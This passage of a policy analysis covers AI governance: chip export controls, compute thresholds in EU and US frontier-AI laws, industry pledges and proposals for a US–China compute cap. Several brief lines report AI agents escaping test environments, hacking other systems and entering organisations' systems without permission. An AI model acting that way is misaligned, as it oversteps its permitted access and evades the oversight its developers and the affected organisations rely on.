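3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. One would measure how long a chip takes to answer a coded message, because a chip moved from Europe to China would reply slightly late.
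4. Members stop selling large quantities to countries outside the system.

The third step could ease a problem with the nuclear bargain, which gave countries a version of the restricted technology in return for restraint. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a country could use them for ordinary work but could not easily join thousands of them to train a frontier model.

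The case for the plan depends on the small number of suppliers. Belfield notes that the key companies are in five allied countries (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) and that many stages of production involve only one to three firms. By comparison, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough and then leave.

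But a side payment is worth only as much as it adds to what the country could get elsewhere. Suppose a country values imported chips at 5 (again an invented figure). If it has no other source, S is 5. If domestic or smuggled chips would give it 4 anyway, S falls to 1, even though the exporters offer the same thing. Belfield concedes that the plan would encourage smuggling, domestic production and methods that need less compute, but wrote in 2024 that Chinese independence was "years if not decades away".

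The H200 sales are a rough test of how much China would give up for access to American chips. The United States asked for money and some checks on buyers, but no limit on training, and Beijing still kept most of the chips out of the mainland. Since Beijing restricted the chips even when they came without inspectors, it seems unlikely to accept inspectors in exchange for access. However, the H200 was already a generation old, and Beijing might value the newest chips much more. Belfield expects the agency to start without China in any case, partly because China objects to the existing export controls.

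Suppliers also have to keep their promise to sell chips to certified countries and refuse others. Belfield thought in 2024 that bipartisan support would sustain the controls for the foreseeable future. Support in Congress did last, but the president could still license sales, and the 25 percent tariff gave his government a financial reason to do so. A country deciding whether to join would have to consider that outsiders might soon be able to buy the same chips. It would also have to consider that the H20 went from legal to restricted and back within a few months, and that H200 sales stopped after one large quarter. A treaty could make the promise more reliable by binding members to it, whoever was in office.

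The reward is more likely to work with countries such as Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have no comparable chip industry. Belfield expects the Gulf states to resent the conditions, but the UAE has already negotiated with the United States over access to chips. According to Rhodium Group, the security terms of that deal were meant to keep Chinese suppliers out of the UAE's data centres. If Huawei could export enough good chips, the UAE could decline such terms and buy from China instead, as could any other country the agency refused to certify.

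## Laws and pledges that bind only the largest AI developers

Governments have also divided burdens unequally among companies. Since 2024, the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that place extra duties on developers of the largest AI models and exempt almost everyone else. These duties include testing models, publishing safety plans and reporting accidents. The laws use compute thresholds to determine who is covered, but they do not cap compute. The leading companies have also made voluntary pledges, and in 2026 several of their chief executives called for a slower pace across the industry.

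### Which developers the laws cover

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. The American laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP and add a test of company size.

| | Compute threshold | Company size | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025) | 10²⁵ FLOP | No test | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents | 3% of world turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
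| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The same | Similar, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Above $50 million to be covered, above $500 million for the full duties | Publish a framework, report incidents, pass outside audits twice a year | $1 million a day |

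The last of these is a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws and notes that the state laws' lighter duties apply regardless of a company's revenue. Under the trade described in *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, companies would accept federal duties, and for three years states could not enforce their own laws on how anyone develops AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

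In July the two sponsors turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It sorts developers by both revenue and spending, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period. A start-up that trained a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP for $200 million would have only the lightest duties.

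Congress has passed neither version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

The American thresholds cover roughly five companies. Tech Times names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the developers the draft would audit, and Meta is large enough to join them if it trains above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European threshold is lower and also covers smaller developers such as France's Mistral. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reports that South Korea and China also use reference points near 10²⁶. Followers therefore face some such rules at home.

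### How a fixed threshold ages

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold catches more developers each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10²⁶. They also considered a moving threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would catch a fairly steady number of new models, about 14 to 16 a year.

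Trump's adviser David Sacks made the same complaint in October about a draft bill from Anthropic that would apply from 10²⁵ FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The forecast above supports the direction of his claim, that the bill would cover more companies over time, at least if it has no test of company size.

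Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because equally capable models can fall below the compute thresholds. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much in two years, or 1.25×10²⁵, and would fall outside the American laws but not the European one. Eight months later it would take about 6×10²⁴ and fall outside both.

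This has arguably happened already. DeepSeek built R1, its rival to the best American models, on a base model called V3. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters active at each step (37 billion for V3) times the number of text fragments in the training data (14.8 trillion). That gives about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for V3, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

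A moving threshold solves only the first problem, and it is awkward to apply because a developer would need to know its rivals' compute to work out its own duties. The EU has more flexibility than the American states. The Commission can change the number and designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or number of users. Under California's law, a state department only recommends new definitions each year. A compute threshold could go out of date in two or three years, compared with about two decades for Kyoto's fixed list of industrialised states.

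### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

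1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law, and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start".

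Participation was good, since Meta and xAI signed along with the companies that had been asking for rules. But the accord is shallow. It doesn't limit compute or the pace of development, and a company could keep every promise in it without delaying a model. No Chinese developer signed, but the accord requires so little that it puts the signatories at little disadvantage against Chinese rivals.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

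Amodei had called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The heads of the other leading labs supported the idea the same day. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and proposes five elements for a law on frontier developers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

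1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined procedure.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
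5. Further rules moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The second element amounts to licensing, and the last two would make this plan go deeper than any law now in force. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that a company that has trained a much more capable model should have to wait before using it to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During that time, the company's researchers would have to rely on the previous model.

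The wait would probably disadvantage the leader most. If "much more capable" means more capable than any existing model, a follower whose new model only matches the leader's could use it immediately. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project had already published stricter options in August, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It suggests starting with a temporary halt to improvements. A later rule would make companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including making models more capable. An alternative is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period, in which companies could use a model for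 AI research only about nine months after it finished training. If a company finished a new model every six months, its researchers would always be one or two models behind under the nine-month rule, but would have the newest model about half the time under a 90-day wait.

They prefer a limit on risk itself, enforced by outside assessors. Their example is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, which would compound to about 11 percent over a year. They concede that such assessments are subjective and that a bad government could abuse them.

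### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a large lab can spread over one family of models but a small firm that customises many models for business clients could not afford. In September he had argued that the labs could slow down without asking anyone, and that liability for faulty products should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

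Supporters of regulation reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. That doesn't address Sacks's point about cost, and it would justify putting more duties on small firms. The thresholds are a better answer, because a firm that adapts existing models for clients spends far less than $1 billion on AI and the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers would not apply to it. Amodei also argues that it isn't enough for labs to restrain themselves, because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

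There is better evidence for another kind of capture, in which large companies weaken their own duties. Politico published Anthropic's draft bill in October, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm to the developer and its users. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill would also override California's and New York's laws.

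Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research. Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws. Amodei's November plan is stronger, with licensed testers and the power to block training. But a company that asks for limits in principle may still bargain for loose ones, much as states did at Kyoto.

### Compliance so far

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The main Chinese developers did not sign either. Companies that refuse the code must still comply with the Act.

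The European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover such tests.

California's law requires a company to follow its own published framework, which has already caused a dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Chayes and Chayes describe similar disputes over unclear wording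 in treaties, but in this case OpenAI had written the rule itself and benefited from its unclear wording.

Companies have disclosed some of their failures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. This is weak evidence of good compliance, since nobody outside the companies can count the incidents they did not report. The laws are also too new, and mostly too undemanding, to show whether a company would obey them if that meant giving up its lead.

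### Commitments that depend on rivals

Several large AI developers have safety policies that let them relax their commitments if others do not match them. In April 2025 OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change will not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some measures depends on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

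Anthropic's policy once committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, though a footnote let it lower those safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Time magazine, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

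These clauses resemble the escalator clause in the London naval treaty, but that clause kept the agreement together by letting the other members expand in proportion. An AI company applies its clause alone and by its own judgement, and its rivals may respond by relaxing their own policies. In the condition for staying in an agreement, B is zero for a company that restrains itself alone, so it is not surprising that these promises include such clauses.

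Anthropic has nevertheless restrained itself a little. Stanton reports that it now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research on future models, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security. It proposes that everyone wait four to six times as long before using new models for such research. The difference is a rough measure of how much more restraint Anthropic will accept when its rivals are bound too, although Amodei may also want time to test the idea.

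Companies could try to close this gap by promising each other to slow down, but American competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, and Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, notes that Congress already had such a bill. A law requiring every company to slow down should avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other.

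### Leakage to companies outside the rules

Unlike a steelworks, a model can be copied, so its capabilities can reach companies the rules do not bind without anyone moving.

Distillation is the cheapest route. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model, using about 800,000 examples to improve much smaller models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The number of exchanges does not show how much the companies learned. Anthropic also had an interest in publicising the case, because it campaigns for tighter export controls.

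A simple compute threshold misses distilled models because the compute used to train the stronger model does not count towards the total of the model that copies it. New York's RAISE bill as first introduced, in the text published by the State Senate, also counted models made by distilling a frontier model as frontier models. To enforce this, a regulator would have to prove where a model's training data came from, and a developer abroad has little reason to help.

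Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, which spreads capabilities more completely and can't be undone. Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models. If American rules delay the leading models or make them more expensive, some customers will switch to the Chinese ones, much as buyers of carbon-heavy goods can switch to suppliers in countries without emissions targets. That would reduce the leading developers' revenue more than it would reduce the risk.

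Theft takes more effort. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while he was working with Chinese firms. The EU and California both require leading developers to plan for the security of their model weights, so these laws may reduce such theft even as they add costs.

Relocation has mattered less so far. The EU regulates any model offered there, wherever it was trained, so a developer cannot escape the rules by moving its head office. It can instead withhold a product. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, excludes users based in the EU. A rule that limited training itself would give companies a stronger reason to move their training runs abroad.

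### Whether slowing the leaders slows the followers

Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown by pointing to competition from China, and leakage seems to support him. Lifland and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models and stealing American algorithms, slower American progress would give them weaker models and worse algorithms to copy, so China would slow down too, even without an agreement.

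Gan's figures allow a rough test. If a follower six months behind the leader gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, the other 19 percent comes from its own work. Suppose the follower is keeping pace with the leader, and diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap. Each month of lead then adds 13.5 percent of the leader's original speed to the follower's. If the leader halves its speed, the gap narrows until it equals 2.3 months of progress at the original speed. At that point diffusion adds 31 percent to the follower's own 19 percent, so both move at half the original speed and the gap stays constant.

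So the follower slows down, as Lifland and colleagues argue, but the leader loses more than half of its lead. The leader keeps some lead unless it slows to below 19 percent of its old speed. This result depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from its own work. If half did, halving the leader's speed would eventually erase the lead.

Amodei wants to combine domestic limits with stronger export controls, blocks on Chinese use of foreign data centres, better security and a crackdown on distillation. Export controls would slow Chinese developers' own work, while the other measures would mostly reduce what they gain from American developers. Preventing distillation and theft would help preserve the American lead, but it would also make American restraint less effective at slowing China. If diffusion stopped entirely, Chinese developers would progress at the speed of their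 own research, regardless of any limits the United States placed on its own companies.

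## Proposals for a compute cap between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China caps the compute its developers may use to train a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, draft a treaty that would. They want to stop progress towards AI far more capable than people until it can be made safe, which they think could take decades.

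### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run. Anyone could train a smaller model without permission.

To enforce these limits, governments would look for existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, gather them in monitored data centres, and track new chips as manufacturers produced them. Outside these sites, nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each H100 performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use for breaking the ban.

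That would change if training methods kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, which cuts the compute needed to a third each year. After two years, the same 16 chips could do in under seven months what would have taken them five years. A single invention can also bring a large reduction at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

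The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable or would help people evade inspection. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

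The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and at first they would be its only members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, so other states would have to join. States that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and could impose sanctions on them. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project.

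The superpowers enforced the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in much the same way, but under this draft the two leading states would also give up what they forbid to others, which should make the agreement easier for other states to accept. Scher and colleagues expect the council to add states with special leverage over AI. The obvious candidates are the other centres of chipmaking, but these include Taiwan, which China could hardly accept as a fellow member.

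### Low caps and high caps

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is so low that developers in both countries exceeded it long ago. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about 5×10²⁴. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 20 times the limit. Developers in both countries would have to stop training models this large, so each country would benefit from the other's restraint from the first day. B, in the condition for staying in an agreement, would therefore be well above zero for both.

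Under a cap near the frontier, like the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in the earlier example, the leader gives up less but at first gets almost nothing in return.

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan. Some of that lead would survive, because the draft lets people keep using existing models. American companies would keep whatever advantage their best models had when the ban began, and they would have far more chips to run them on. Scher and colleagues add that if developers had already trained dangerous models by then, governments would have to restrict the use of models as well as their training.

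### The gap in capability and the gap in compute

The United States and China are much closer in what their models can do than in how much computing power they have. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis published by the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China but leads in research by only a few months.

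Views of the capability gap varied during 2026, perhaps partly because speakers had different purposes. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported that in January senior figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu gave China only a slim chance of catching up, citing American chip controls as one obstacle. One analyst suggested they were trying to persuade Beijing to let them buy from Nvidia. By July, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) was describing the best Chinese models as almost equal to American ones.

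Chinese labs have also reorganised their work to manage with fewer chips, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which draws on conversations around China's main AI conference. The labs still wanted more advanced chips, and they spent engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones.

Comparing the best model from each country can make the two countries look nearly equal, even though one could run nine times as many copies of its model.

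### Dividing 90 units against 10

Suppose there are 100 units of AI compute, of which the United States has 90 and China has 10. The table shows three possible limits on each country's total.

| | American limit | Chinese limit | Ratio of the limits | First American cut | First Chinese cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | none (has 90) | none (has 10) | 9:1 today | 0 | 0 |
| Same total cap for both | 20 | 20 | 1:1 | 70 | 0 |
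| Both halve | 45 | 5 | 9:1 | 45 | 5 |
| 80 units split 5:3 | 50 | 30 | 1.67:1 | 40 | 0 |

If both countries were capped at 20 units of compute, the United States would start with 20 and China with 10, all it has. The United States would switch off more than three-quarters of its compute while China kept building. If China's stock doubled every year, it would reach the cap after one year.

The United States and China could each describe the rule it preferred as "equal". If both countries halved their compute, they would give up the same proportion, but the United States would still have nine times as much as China (45 against 5), and China could not narrow the gap while the agreement lasted.

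The 5:3 split uses the ratio that the 1922 naval treaty set for the American and Japanese navies. Japan eventually rejected the limit of 60 percent of American strength, although by the American count it had roughly that much when it signed. China has about 11 percent as much compute as the United States, so the same ratio would let it triple its compute while the United States gave up nearly half. Even so, Beijing might object to a treaty that formally ranked it second, and an American president would find such terms very hard to defend in Congress.

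Any of these rules would also leave the United States with idle chips. If it only locked them away, it could leave the agreement and soon be back at 90 units. Scher and colleagues accept this risk in their draft, which does not require members to destroy existing chips. They estimate that if members scrapped the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The naval powers scrapped their surplus battleships, but those ships had no commercial use. However, chips become outdated quickly, so a locked-away stock would lose much of its military and commercial value within a few years.

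### What a cap per training run leaves out

Scher and colleagues would limit the size of each training run, not a country's total compute. In the example, suppose the limit is 2 units per run. Both countries have enough compute for a run of that size, so they can train equally large models. If each has one run under way, the United States has 88 of its 90 units left for other purposes and China has 8 of its 10. The American advantage in compute for those other purposes is then 11:1, compared with 9:1 in total compute. If five American companies each have a run under way, it is still 10:1.

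Parrack similarly calculates that if China spent half of its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 85 units left for running models and China would have 5, a ratio of about 17 to 1.

The remaining compute determines how much work AI can do for each country. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy nine times as many AI workers across its economy and armed forces. A company could also use spare compute to run more small experiments, or to have existing models write training data for the next one. The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft would restrict the experiments, but the United States would keep its advantage in running models.

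A total cap would reduce that advantage, but it would also restrict ordinary services, which use the same chips. Negotiators could instead cap only the compute each country uses for research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish research from serving customers, which is much harder than counting chips.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Parrack accepts the safety case for slowing down and asks whether doing so would endanger American security. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs use for it, while companies continue to deploy AI.

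Parrack thinks the United States might lose little speed, because racing causes setbacks too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A slower pace would also give labs time to improve their security, which matters because a lead of a few months is worth little if a rival can steal the best model.

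The main argument is about compute. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage makes the American lab only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the speed of research. The 1.9 figure is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed generally scales with the square root of compute, the American lab could match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its own compute. It could also use twice as much compute for research as the rival, advance about 1.4 times as fast and have more than 40 percent left for safety, security and customers.

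This is a good argument against the view that any slowdown would let China win, but it has weak points. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If China put all 10 units into one project and five American labs had 18 each, an American lab would have only 1.8 times as much compute and be about 1.3 times as fast. The argument also assumes that the American advantage in compute will last, which depends partly on export controls that Washington has changed repeatedly. Having nine times as many AI workers would also help the United States less if China's AI workers became much more capable.

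Amodei also wants to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. In his September essay, he proposes that evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate with each other, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The evaluators could check promises to slow down, like the bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

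The tighter chip controls he wants would limit how far China could get if it refused an agreement or broke it. They could also help a pause last longer, because in Gan's model the build-up of chips eventually makes a pause unsustainable.

Chip controls are a problem because they are one of the things China most resents. People who spoke to Asia Society said export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as their main grievance. Several argued that American limits on compute can make Chinese AI less safe.

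### Chinese objections

The Chinese foreign ministry responded two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI, according to the Fortune report *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown the same day and wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

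Many in China suspect that the United States wants to preserve its lead. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, argues that the American companies are trying to protect their market dominance. It points out that they were still expanding their computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares when their chief executives called for restraint.

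Senior advisers rejected the idea again at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the South China Morning Post's report. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and continues to innovate.

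Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, had given a different reason in September. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) reports Xu's view that Chinese labs should build faster because they cannot yet perceive the risks that American labs describe. If the most dangerous behaviour appears only in models more advanced than China's, a slowdown now would mainly prevent accidents in American labs, and China would lose its chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a similar situation, in which the leader pauses and the follower races.

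The charge that a compute cap would contain China is fair for only some caps. Halving both countries' compute would keep China at a ninth of the American level, and a cap on each training run would increase the American advantage in running models. But if both countries had to stay below 20 units, the United States would give up 70 and China would give up nothing. American advocates have made the charge easier to believe by promising to preserve the American lead and by asking for chip controls at the same time.

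Xu's argument is harder to answer. China has some interest in American restraint, since an AI that escaped from an American lab could do damage in China too. But if the American companies slowed down by themselves, China would get that benefit without promising anything.

None of these advisers and executives speaks for the Chinese government, and their public statements may be opening positions in a negotiation. They did leave some room for agreement. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. The Hong Kong panellists reportedly agreed that the industry already has to deal with AI systems that help build their successors. A limit on using AI in this way might therefore be easier to discuss with Beijing than a limit on compute.

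### The threat of throttling

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a mutual deal, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI. Withholding chips is the obvious way to do that.

To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose China values an open race at 5 and a deal that leaves it behind for some years at 4, so it refuses the deal. If the United States could make racing harder, and China valued a race under those conditions at only 2, it would accept. If China had enough domestic chips to keep the value of racing at 4.5, it would refuse the deal despite the threat.

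China also has to believe that the United States would carry out the threat if China refused, and would stop if China agreed. American policy on chip sales has changed too often to make either promise convincing. A promise to stop also conflicts with Amodei's position. If the United States kept its controls whatever China did, China would gain nothing by signing, so the controls could protect the American lead but could not be used to bargain.

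Better terms could work as well as a threat. If the agreement let China's allowance rise to equal that of the United States over ten years, China might value it at 6 and sign without pressure. That would satisfy Goldstein and Salib's condition that second place not be permanent, but the United States would have to accept eventually losing its lead. A U.S. government unwilling to accept that would probably need the threat, which would tend to confirm the Chinese view that the cap is meant to contain China.

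### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI, but they agreed on no limit on compute or on training.

The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). In Washington in September, they named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

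Before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

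Kanchwala reports that the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear in early December, and that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Gong proposed that the two sides should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

These agreements are shallow, so even perfect compliance would reveal little about how either country would behave under a cap. They could still be useful. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. An incident channel also avoids unequal burdens because neither country has to give up compute.

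### Sharing the benefits

The leader could make a cap more attractive by sharing what its AI produces. In the example, the United States might set aside 15 of its 90 units for Chinese users. This would change the usable balance from 90 against 10 to 75 against 25 without requiring either side to build or scrap chips.

China would probably value those 15 units much less than 15 of its own. An American government could cut off access in a dispute, and American companies might be able to see what Chinese customers were doing. Beijing's rationing of the H200 suggests it would take such dependence seriously. The United States would also worry that Chinese developers could use the access for distillation.

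Money or AI-designed medicines would avoid both problems, since they do not help anyone train a model and the giver cannot easily take them back. Removing Chinese companies from American blacklists would be simpler still. Asia Society found that its Chinese contacts requested this goodwill gesture most, and some described it as requiring little of Washington and highly symbolic for Beijing. But it would be a weak guarantee over a long agreement, because a later administration could blacklist the companies again.

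Access to AI is more promising as compensation for states that have no realistic prospect of building frontier models. The access Scher and colleagues propose could be worth more to these states than the right to train models they could not afford.

### Two vetoes

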